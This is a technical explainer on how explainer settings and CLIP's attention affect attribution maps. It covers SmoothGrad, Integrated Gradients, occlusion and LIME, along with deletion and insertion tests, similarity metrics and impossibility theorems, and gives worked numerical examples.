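# How explainer settings and CLIP's attention affect the reliability of attribution maps

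## Attribution maps, their settings and CLIP's attention

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each part of an input (a pixel, a patch of an image, a word) for its contribution to a model's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "tennis ball", the map should show which pixels contributed to that label. Researchers also call these maps saliency maps or sensitivity maps. The procedure that produces one is called an explainer, and there are dozens of them.

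Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write an explainer as a function of three things:

a = A(f, x, H)

Here f is the model, x is the image and H is the set of settings, such as a noise level, a patch size or a random seed. The result a holds one number between −1 and 1 for every pixel, positive where the pixel counts towards the model's score and negative where it counts against it. The settings are not model weights, so changing H does not change the prediction, but it may well change the map.

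An attribution map can change with the explainer's settings even when the classifier's prediction stays the same. Bansal and colleagues showed this by placing a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a black image 224 pixels wide, sliding a square patch across the image and recording how far the classifier's score fell at each position. Patches 5, 17 or 29 pixels wide hid too little of the ball to change the score, so the map was blank, as if nothing in the image mattered. The ball showed up only with patches 41 or 53 pixels wide. When the ball was just 19 pixels wide, the highlighted square grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball.

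People act on attribution maps. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied an explainer to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They expected specialists to use the maps to decide how far to trust the network, settle borderline grades and choose further tests. Developers also use maps for debugging. When Sundararajan, Taly and Yan saw that a chemistry network's maps gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, they traced this to a fault in the architecture. The harm a wrong map does depends on the user, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*. A false positive is serious for a loan applicant who changes the listed features to get a different decision. A scientist looking for leads in a protein model can weed out false positives but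 would miss a discovery because of a false negative.

### The explainers and their settings

The gradient map is the simplest explainer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it on image classifiers. It is the derivative of the model's score S for a class with respect to the image:

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

Each entry in a gradient map measures how much the score would change if one pixel changed very slightly. The formula has no settings, but the user must choose how to display the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the choice between signed and absolute values changes the impression a map gives. A few pixels also have such large gradients that the rest of the map may look almost black unless the user caps them, for example at the 99th percentile.

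Gradient maps are notoriously noisy. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that a person could not tell apart, so that its value at any one image means little. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the n gradient maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

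SmoothGrad's main settings are the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies n. Smilkov and colleagues preferred a σ of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond n = 50. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth. A third, easily missed setting is whether to average signed or absolute gradients. The original formula averages signed gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explainers, defines SmoothGrad as an average of absolute ones. The two versions differ wherever a pixel's gradient changes sign between noisy copies.

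Noise is one problem with gradients and flatness is another. Take the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x rises from 0 to 1 the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, although x is the only thing that lifted the output. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients for this situation. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, and the explainer averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

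IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output and i is the index of a pixel. In the example, with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to the change in the output, F(x) − F(x′).

The settings are the baseline and the number of steps, m, in the sum that approximates the integral. The sum rule provides a check on m. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the attributions within 5 percent of the required total, and they advise adding steps if the total is off. There is no similar check for the baseline. For images they recommend black, but concede that an image of pure noise represents the absence of objects just as well. Sarpong and Commey illustrate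 the baseline's effect with the model f = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. From (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1, because the first has the same value in the baseline and the input.

Other explainers leave gradients alone and change the input instead. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered up portions of an image and watched the classifier's output. This is occlusion, the procedure behind the tennis-ball maps:

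score of region p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Occlusion's settings are the patch size, the stride (how far the patch moves between measurements) and the fill value that replaces the pixels under the patch, such as black or grey.

LIME also hides parts of the image, but many at once:

1. Cut the image into superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour.
2. Make many copies of the image and mask a random selection of superpixels in each.
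3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible superpixels, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
5. Read off the coefficient of each superpixel as its attribution.

The user sets the number of superpixels, the number of copies, the fill value, the weighting rule and the random seed. Step 2 is random, so running it again with a new seed can produce a different map.

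Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, a kind of image model whose layers produce stacks of small feature maps. Call the k-th feature map of a chosen layer Aᵏ. Then, for the class score f,

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(i, j)), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how strongly the score responds to it, adds the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive part. Its main setting is the layer that supplies the feature maps. The result has that layer's coarse resolution, so the user must enlarge it to the size of the image, which partly explains the smooth blobs typical of Grad-CAM.

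A seventh explainer, attention rollout, applies to transformers and makes sense only once attention is clear. CLIP is a good place to see it.

### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a text match. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors of the same length (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

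The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which first cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. A linear layer converts each patch into a vector, called a token, and the encoder adds information about the patch's position. The encoder also puts one extra token at the front, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

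The 197 tokens now pass through a series of layers, and in each layer they exchange information by self-attention. Every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. With these stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Softmax turns each row of it into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values, in which a token counts for more if its key fits the query. A layer does this several times in parallel, in so-called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. It adds the result to the token's previous state, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer CLIP takes the class token's state, applies a linear projection, and has its image embedding.

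The text encoder is a transformer too. It brackets the text with a start marker and an end marker, and Radford and colleagues take the final state at the end marker as the summary of the whole text. Another linear projection maps it into the same space as the image embedding. CLIP's score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

S = (F_I · F_T) / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖)

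It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Contrastive training makes the score meaningful. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained on batches of N = 32,768. A batch allows N² pairings, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones, by having the model pick out the right text for each image and the right image for each text. To classify a photograph, a user embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the one with the highest score. This procedure never gives the model an object's location in the image, so whatever CLIP has learned about location is a by-product.

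### Attention maps, similarity maps and gradient-based maps

Three sorts of heatmap circulate as explanations of CLIP, and they measure different things. The difference comes from a detail of the architecture that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, spell out: the score uses the final state of the class token only, and CLIP discards the final states of all the patch tokens. In the last layer, patches reach the score solely through what the class token draws from them,

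o = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ, with λᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ/√d)

where q is the class token's query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i.

An attention map shows the weights λᵢ. These weights don't depend on the text, so a photograph has the same map for "dog" and "frisbee". They also don't reflect the content of the values they multiply. Suppose the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.7 and patch 2 a weight of 0.3. If the value of patch 1 has no component that affects the match with "dog", and the value of patch 2 adds 1 to the match per unit of weight, then the patches contribute 0 and 0.3, even though the attention map gives patch 1 the larger weight.

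Attention rollout extends the same idea to all layers. Sarpong and Commey give it as a product:

Ã = Πₗ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2

A⁽ˡ⁾ is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged. The class token's row of Ã becomes the map. The user chooses which layers to include and how to merge the heads, most often by averaging. Like a single attention map, rollout does not use the text or the value vectors.

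A similarity map depends on the text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, define it as the cosine similarity between each patch's final embedding and the text embedding, stretched to the size of the image and rescaled so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. CLIP discards these patch embeddings, so the map shows which patch tokens resemble the text but not whether the score depended on them. Li and colleagues also found that the maps often give higher values to the background than to the object. The rescaling can also make small differences look large. If all the similarities lie between 0.20 and 0.22, the map still runs from the coldest colour to the hottest.

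Gradient-based maps start from the score itself and ask how it responds to something inside the model. Grad-ECLIP, the explainer of Zhao and colleagues, combines the weights and values with a gradient:

Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c), with w_c = ∂S/∂o_c

The index c runs over the components of the vectors. Because w_c comes from the score, the map depends on the text, and a patch whose value is irrelevant to the text gets no attribution, however much attention it receives. The derivation is approximate. Zhao and colleagues also found the softmax weights too sparse to make useful maps, so in practice they replace them with a gentler rescaling of q · kᵢ, which CLIP itself does not compute. Grad-CAM has to be applied one layer earlier, because the score does not use the final patch tokens and its gradient with respect to them is therefore zero.

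Every map in this group displays the number for token i on tile i of the image. But by the last layer, token i has mixed with all the other tokens over many layers and may hold little information about its own tile.

### Faithfulness, stability and localization

A map can be good in at least three ways. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. Stability is how little the map changes when something that should not matter changes. Localization is how well the high scores fall on the object people have marked. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues note that the property called robustness in one paper is called stability, or even fidelity, in another.

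An explainer can easily have one of these properties without the others. One that returns the same grey square for every input is perfectly stable but gives the user no information. Localization and faithfulness diverge whenever a model uses context. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlights the leaf. If the classifier does use the leaf, a map that stays inside the outline of the butterfly localizes better but is less faithful. It is tempting to mistake good localization for faithfulness, because a heatmap that closely matches the object looks like a good explanation even when the model relied on something else.

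The definition of stability depends on a judgement about what "should not matter". A random seed clearly should not matter. Neither should an invisible change to the image, as long as the model's behaviour stays the same, and Subhash and colleagues observe that users tend to apply an explanation of one input to others that look similar. Changing the baseline, however, changes the comparison, and Sarpong and Commey argue that the map should then change too. Patch size falls in between, because a larger patch tests a larger region, but few users who choose 29 pixels over 41 have a reason for it.

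### Deletion and insertion tests

Nobody has the true map for a trained network, so researchers usually test faithfulness by removing parts of the image. In a deletion test, they replace regions with a fill value, from the highest score down, and run the model after every step. If the most important regions have the highest scores, the output drops early. In an insertion test, they start from an image filled entirely with that value and restore the regions in the same order, and the output should rise early. They score each test by the average output over the steps (the area under the curve), which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

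Suppose an image has four patches: a dog's head, its body, some grass and some sky. The model's score for "dog" is 0.9, of which the head supplies 0.5, the body 0.3, the grass 0.1 and the sky nothing. Map 1 gives the patches scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order. Map 2 gives them 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, so its ranking is body, head, sky, grass. The model's output after each step is then:

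| Step | Deletion, map 1 | Deletion, map 2 | Insertion, map 1 | Insertion, map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.775 | 0.70 |

Map 1 wins both tests. Zhao and colleagues also subtract deletion from insertion to get a single figure, here 0.65 against 0.50.

The calculation used only the order of the patches, so a map with scores of 0.8, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would have tied with map 1, although it would look quite different. The example is also simpler than real models, because its patches contribute independently. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "car", deleting the first wheel changes nothing but inserting it changes a great deal, so the two tests may give different maps the best score.

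The results of tests on attribution maps also depend on the tests' own settings. Bansal and colleagues replace pixels with zeros and track the probability of the class. Zhao and colleagues remove 0.5 percent of the pixels at each of 100 steps, stopping when half the image is gone, and track CLIP's classification accuracy over the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Figures from the two protocols are therefore not comparable. The value used to replace removed pixels needs the most care, because a half-blackened photograph is unlike the images the model was trained on, and the class probability or accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

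### Measuring how alike two maps are

Studying the stability of attribution maps requires a measure of how similar two maps are. Bansal and colleagues use Spearman correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM), and a correlation between histograms of the maps' edge directions. Other work counts the top-scoring patches that two maps share.

Spearman correlation compares rankings. With n regions and no ties,

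ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of region i. Maps 1 and 2 above rank every patch one place apart, so the squared differences sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. Every region counts equally, which can be a nuisance: in a map of 50,000 pixels most of the ranking concerns background pixels with scores close to zero, and noise there can drag ρ down while the part that a reader looks at stays put.

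SSIM comes from research on image quality and compares maps as pictures. Within a small window it computes

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

from the two means μ, the two variances σ² and the covariance σₐ_b, with small constants c₁ and c₂ to prevent division by zero. The window slides over the maps and the results are averaged. Identical maps score 1. So do any two windows that are both blank, which means that two sparse maps can reach a high SSIM while their few bright spots lie in different places.

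The top-k overlap of two maps is the number of patches in the top k of both, divided by k. It depends only on which patches score highest. For maps 1 and 2, the overlap is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2, so k is another setting that a paper should report. The overlap expected by chance also depends on k. With CLIP's 196 patches and k = 20, two random maps share about two patches on average, so an overlap of 0.1 is no sign of agreement.

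## What follows from the formulas alone

Some facts about attribution maps follow from the definitions of the explainers, without any experiment, and hold for any model that meets their assumptions. One concerns the explainers' settings, which fall into two kinds.

### Settings that change the question and settings that limit error

Some explainer settings affect only numerical error, so they matter less the longer the explainer runs. Integrated Gradients with a million steps gives practically the same map as with two million, and an average over a million noisy copies hardly depends on the random seed. Other settings are part of the question the user is asking about the model, so they matter however long the explainer runs. For example, a black baseline and a grey one define two different integrals, and more computation does not bring their results together.

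| Explainer | Settings that change the question | Settings that limit numerical error |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | noise level σ; signed or absolute average | number of copies n; seed |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline | number of steps m |
| Occlusion | patch size; fill value | stride |
| LIME | superpixels; fill value; weighting rule | number of copies; seed |
| Grad-CAM | layer | none |
| Information bottleneck | layer; compression strength | noise samples; optimisation steps |

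The new explainer in the last row adds noise to the activations inside a network. Sarpong and Commey describe it as optimising the noise at each location to suppress as much information about the image as possible while preserving the prediction. These aims conflict, and a weight β, the compression strength, sets how much suppressing information counts relative to preserving the prediction. Suppose that region 1 adds 0.5 to the model's score, region 2 adds 0.1, and keeping either one retains one unit of information. A region is then worth keeping if it adds more than β, so the exact solution is a map that shows both regions when β = 0.05, only region 1 when β = 0.2, and neither when β = 0.6.

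Occlusion involves no randomness, so more computing could not have removed any error from the blank tennis-ball maps of Bansal and colleagues. Patch size matters whenever one region can stand in for another. In the example of the car's two wheels, a patch scores 0 if it covers one wheel and gets the full score if it covers both.

Numerical error, by contrast, shrinks at a predictable rate. For the earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2 with baseline 0, the exact attribution is 1. With an odd number m of equal steps and the gradient taken at the end of each step, the sum is 1 − 1/m, which gives 0.8 with 5 steps, 0.96 with 25 and 0.992 with 125.

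The distinction matters most when two maps disagree. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both maps explain the same output with the same baseline and the same notion of a missing feature, then comparing each map with a run that uses more compute. An explainer is unstable if it ranks the regions differently across runs with identical settings, but two explainers that disagree may both be right if their baselines differ.

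### SmoothGrad explains a smoothed model

The noise level σ in SmoothGrad looks like a numerical setting, because Smilkov and colleagues added the noise to clean up the map. But σ also determines which function the map explains. Define a smoothed model whose score at x is the original model's average score over noisy versions of x:

f̃_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

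Taking the gradient of both sides, and moving it inside the average, gives

∇f̃_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Signed SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so its map is the gradient of f̃_σ, up to sampling error. Moving the gradient inside the average requires mild conditions. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) assumes a bounded output in its proof, and Sarpong and Commey assume a gradient that grows no faster than a polynomial. A ReLU network meets the second condition because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. In the derivation of *AdaptGrad* (2024), σ therefore sets the value that the average approaches as the number of copies grows.

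The noise level σ can change which feature SmoothGrad ranks first. For example, let f = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + 0.25x₂, with features that run from 0 to 1, and let x₁ = 0.4. The gradient for feature 2 is always 0.25. The gradient for feature 1 is 0 at the input itself but 1 in every noisy copy where x₁ exceeds 0.5, so its SmoothGrad score is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.1. This is 0.16 for σ = 0.1 and 0.31 for σ = 0.2, so feature 2 ranks first at the lower noise level and feature 1 at the higher one. Both levels lie in the range that Smilkov and colleagues preferred. The rankings use exact expected gradients, so the reversal is not due to sampling error.

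In this example, the change of ranking reveals a bend in the model 0.1 away from the input, which neither map shows on its own. Sarpong and Commey's view that disagreement between maps resting on different choices of this kind reflects only those choices is therefore slightly too strong here.

The number of copies only affects how precisely the average gradient is estimated. The average of n independent gradients with standard deviation s has a standard error of s/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. For feature 1 with σ = 0.2, s is 0.46, and 50 copies give a standard error of 0.065. This is slightly more than the gap between the two features, and nearly one run in five puts them in the wrong order. With 800 copies, the standard error is 0.016 and the wrong order almost never occurs. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change beyond 50 copies, but the order of features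 with similar scores can still vary from seed to seed even when the map looks stable.

All of this concerns signed gradients. The absolute version averages |∂f/∂xᵢ|, and an average of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of an average. For example, if f(x) = |x − 0.5| and x = 0.5, half of the noisy copies have a gradient of 1 and half have −1. The signed average is 0, which is the correct slope because the smoothed model has its minimum there, but the absolute average is 1 for any σ.

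Absolute SmoothGrad therefore measures average steepness, not the gradient of the smoothed model. Averaging also doesn't cancel its noise. If a pixel's gradient is pure noise, normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation s, the signed average approaches 0 as n grows, but the absolute average approaches about 0.8s. Averaging the gradients before taking the absolute value avoids both problems and still produces a map without signs.

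### Two baselines, two exact maps

With Integrated Gradients, changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of features even when the model is linear. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input be (0.2, 1). The gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so a single step gives the exact integral, and each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline.

| Baseline | Change in output | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
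|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.6 − 0 = 1.6 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 × 1 = 1.0 |
| (−0.5, 0.9) | 1.6 − (−0.6) = 2.2 | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 |

Feature 2 ranks first in one map and feature 1 in the other. Each map has the required total, so the sum rule does not favor either one. The first map accounts for the difference between the output of 1.6 and 0, and the second for the difference between 1.6 and −0.6.

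Because of the distance factor, a pixel that has the same colour as the baseline gets an attribution of 0, even if it affects the model's output. With a black baseline, for example, the pure black pixels of a black cat always get 0.

Expected Gradients, a variant that averages over many baselines from the training data, requires choosing a distribution of baselines instead of a single one. This choice can also change which feature ranks first. Weighting the two baselines above equally gives attributions of (1.35, 0.55), which puts feature 1 first, while putting 90% of the weight on the first baseline gives (0.75, 0.91), which puts feature 2 first.

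Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the map as the canonical one. That seems right, but the user still has to decide which comparison matters, and a photograph rarely suggests an obvious one. Researchers have since measured how much the choice of baseline changes maps of real photographs. The problem also extends beyond Integrated Gradients. Subhash and colleagues define faithfulness using a reference value x₀ that replaces features outside the retained set, so the definition itself includes a fill value.

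CLIP needs two baselines because it has two inputs. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, extended Integrated Gradients to pairs of an image patch and a word. Their baselines are a black image r_a and a text of padding tokens r_b. For an image a and a caption b, the attributions of all pairs sum to

S(a, b) − S(r_a, b) − S(a, r_b) + S(r_a, r_b)

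This is close to CLIP's score S(a, b) only if the other terms are close to zero. Suppose the image and caption score 0.30 and the other three scores are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11. The attributions then sum to 0.19. More integration steps would bring the computed sum closer to 0.19, not 0.30.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that even when the user has chosen a baseline and has an exact map, the map may give no information about how the model responds to small changes to the input.

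The main theorem covers explainers that are complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP averages the change in output from adding a feature over all the orders in which the features could be added.

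The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value. Does it rise or fall, for instance? The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. At least part of the baseline lies more than δ away from the input in feature j, and the range of possible inputs extends beyond δ on both sides.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with a function of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this if the behaviour itself is piecewise linear.

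Then any rule that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right across models with the second. Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, which reaches the limit, so no rule can do better than guessing.

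An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.2. Model A falls from 0 to −0.2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.8, then rises with slope 1, returning to 0 at the input. Model B is −A. Completeness gives both models an attribution of f(1) − f(0) = 0, even though A is rising at the input and B is falling. Changing the functions between 0 and 0.8 can produce any other attribution without changing how they behave within δ of the input. This would not work with a baseline of 0.9, which is itself within δ of the input, so the first assumption is needed.

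So a positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to two common uses of attributions: telling an applicant which way to change a feature, and checking whether a model uses something it should not, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how trained networks typically behave, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models. In the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign with probability between ¼ and ½ for a range of baselines. They also trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients,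 SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no better than guessing on the three image datasets.

The image result is less serious than it sounds, because the experiment tested changes to a single pixel by up to 10 percent of its range, whereas people usually use a heatmap to see whether a whole region matters. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment did not test them.

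The theorem is also narrower than some summaries of it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a result about inferring a model's local behaviour from complete and linear attributions. The result does not cover occlusion, Grad-CAM or attention maps, though those methods may still fail. Sarpong and Commey present the theorem more broadly, as proof that no explainer can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties and that disagreement between explainers is therefore unavoidable.

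Several things remain possible. If the model is linear, most explainers recover it. The plain gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. And the user can always skip the map and query the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ. With n random queries, Bilodeau and colleagues get a specificity of 1 and

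sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 percent. However, the number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels at once, a sensitivity above 90 percent takes an estimated 20,000 queries.

How small a change must be for the gradient to predict the direction of its effect depends on how quickly the gradient can change. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the output is guaranteed to move in the direction of the slope for any step shorter than 2|f′|/β, which is 0.2 for a slope of 1 and β = 10. If β is unknown, the user can't rely on the slope at any distance.

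Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turned this dependence on prior knowledge into a general criterion. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even when their size is limited, because a model can bend within a tiny neighbourhood of the input and have any gradient there. They become informative if the rate at which the gradient changes is also limited. SHAP is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited. For the function classes where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of explanations is also uninformative.

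Günther and colleagues proved these results for tabular data and left images to future work, so the results settle nothing about CLIP. They do suggest another way to interpret SmoothGrad. Raising σ makes the smoothed model's gradient change more slowly, so the map is valid over a wider neighbourhood, but for the smoothed model rather than the original.

### What attention weights leave out

Attention maps fall outside these theorems, but CLIP's architecture provides two arguments about them.

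The first explains why a photograph has the same attention map for every text. The score is a product of two vectors,

S = g(image) · h(text)

and Moeller and colleagues build their derivation on the strict independence of the two encoders that compute them. The attention weights in the image encoder arise during the computation of g, so choosing another layer or merging the heads differently cannot make the map for "dog" differ from the map for "car". An attention map might still show which patches shaped the image embedding as a whole. It cannot show which patches made the embedding match "dog".

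This argument does not apply to models in which image and text tokens attend to each other.

The second argument is that a weight is not a contribution. Let t be the direction in which a value must point to increase the match with the text. For the weighted sum o that the class token receives,

t · o = Σᵢ λᵢ (t · vᵢ)

so patch i contributes its weight times the projection of its value on t. If two patches again have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their projections are 0.1 and 1.0, they contribute 0.07 and 0.30. The weights also hide the sign of a contribution. A patch with a weight of 0.5 and a projection of −0.4 lowers the match by 0.20, and the attention map shows it as a bright spot.

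Weights and contributions would give the same ranking if every value had the same positive projection, but the formula doesn't require that. Whether the rankings roughly agree in a trained CLIP has to be tested experimentally.

An attention head's output does not determine its attention weights. In ViT-B/16, each head turns 197 weights into a vector of 64 numbers, so infinitely many other sets of weights would produce the same vector. Similar observations about language models started a published dispute over whether attention counts as an explanation.

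Multiplying each weight by its projection fixes the second problem for one attention step, but the result is harder to interpret once the rest of the network is included. The residual connection adds o to the class token's previous state z, so the match becomes t · z + t · o. If t · z is 0.50 in the example, the two patches supply 0.37 of a total of 0.87. The other 0.50, more than half of the match, comes from earlier layers through the residual connection, possibly from patches that the last layer barely attends to. Attention rollout includes this path, but its formula (A + I)/2 gives the path half of the weight in every layer, whatever the actual sizes of z and o.

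After the attention step, each token passes through a small nonlinear network, which does not keep the contributions separate. For example, a unit might compute ReLU(c − 0.35), where c is the sum of the two patches' contributions. With both patches, c is 0.37 and the output is 0.02. Without patch 1, c is 0.30, and without patch 2, it is 0.07. The output is 0 in both cases, so removing either patch has the same effect on this unit, even though patch 1 contributes 0.07 and patch 2 contributes 0.30. In earlier layers the effects spread further, because every later layer can pass them on to other tokens.

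The cosine divides by the length of the image embedding, so a patch whose value is at right angles to t can still lower the score by making the embedding longer.

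## Sweeps of settings on image classifiers

The formulas show that a setting can change an attribution map, but not how much it changes maps of real photographs. Measuring that requires a sweep, an experiment that varies one or more settings and holds the rest fixed. Bansal and colleagues ran the first systematic sweep in *SAM*, the 2020 study with the tennis-ball maps. Its classifiers are old, but it covers more settings than most of the sweeps from 2025 and 2026.

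### The 2020 study

Bansal and colleagues studied seven explainers: the gradient map, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which they call sliding patch), LIME, Gradient × Input and Meaningful Perturbation. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Meaningful Perturbation uses gradient descent on a mask to search for the smallest area that, once blurred, brings the class score close to zero, so the user has to choose a blur radius, a number of steps and a random starting mask.

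These explainers were applied to two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and to an adversarially trained version of each. Adversarial training alters every training image, within a small limit, in the way that most increases the classifier's error, so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes. It lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.9 to 50.9 percent for GoogLeNet and from 75.6 to 56.3 percent for ResNet-50. The test images were 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four models classified correctly.

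For each setting, Bansal and colleagues made a reference map and compared it with maps of the same image at other values:

| Explainer | Setting | Reference | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | noisy copies | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 |
| SmoothGrad | noise level σ | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | steps | 300 | 10, 150, 450 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 |
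| Meaningful Perturbation | seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Occlusion, wide range | patch width | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 |
| Occlusion, narrow range | patch width | 53 | 52, 54 |
| LIME | seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| LIME | masked copies | 500 | 1,000 |

The supplement gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) for five of these sweeps. Identical maps would score 1.

| Setting varied | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
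|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Patch width, 52 to 54 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Patch width, 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The SmoothGrad row is a little surprising, because the number of copies only limits numerical error. An SSIM of 0.64 therefore suggests that 50 copies, the usual default, are too few to estimate an ordinary GoogLeNet's map precisely. Bansal and colleagues note that the maps may look stable to a person even when the pixel values change. Changing σ also affected the maps of ordinary classifiers more than those of adversarially trained ones. The average Spearman correlation for the adversarially trained GoogLeNet was 2.5 times that of the ordinary one.

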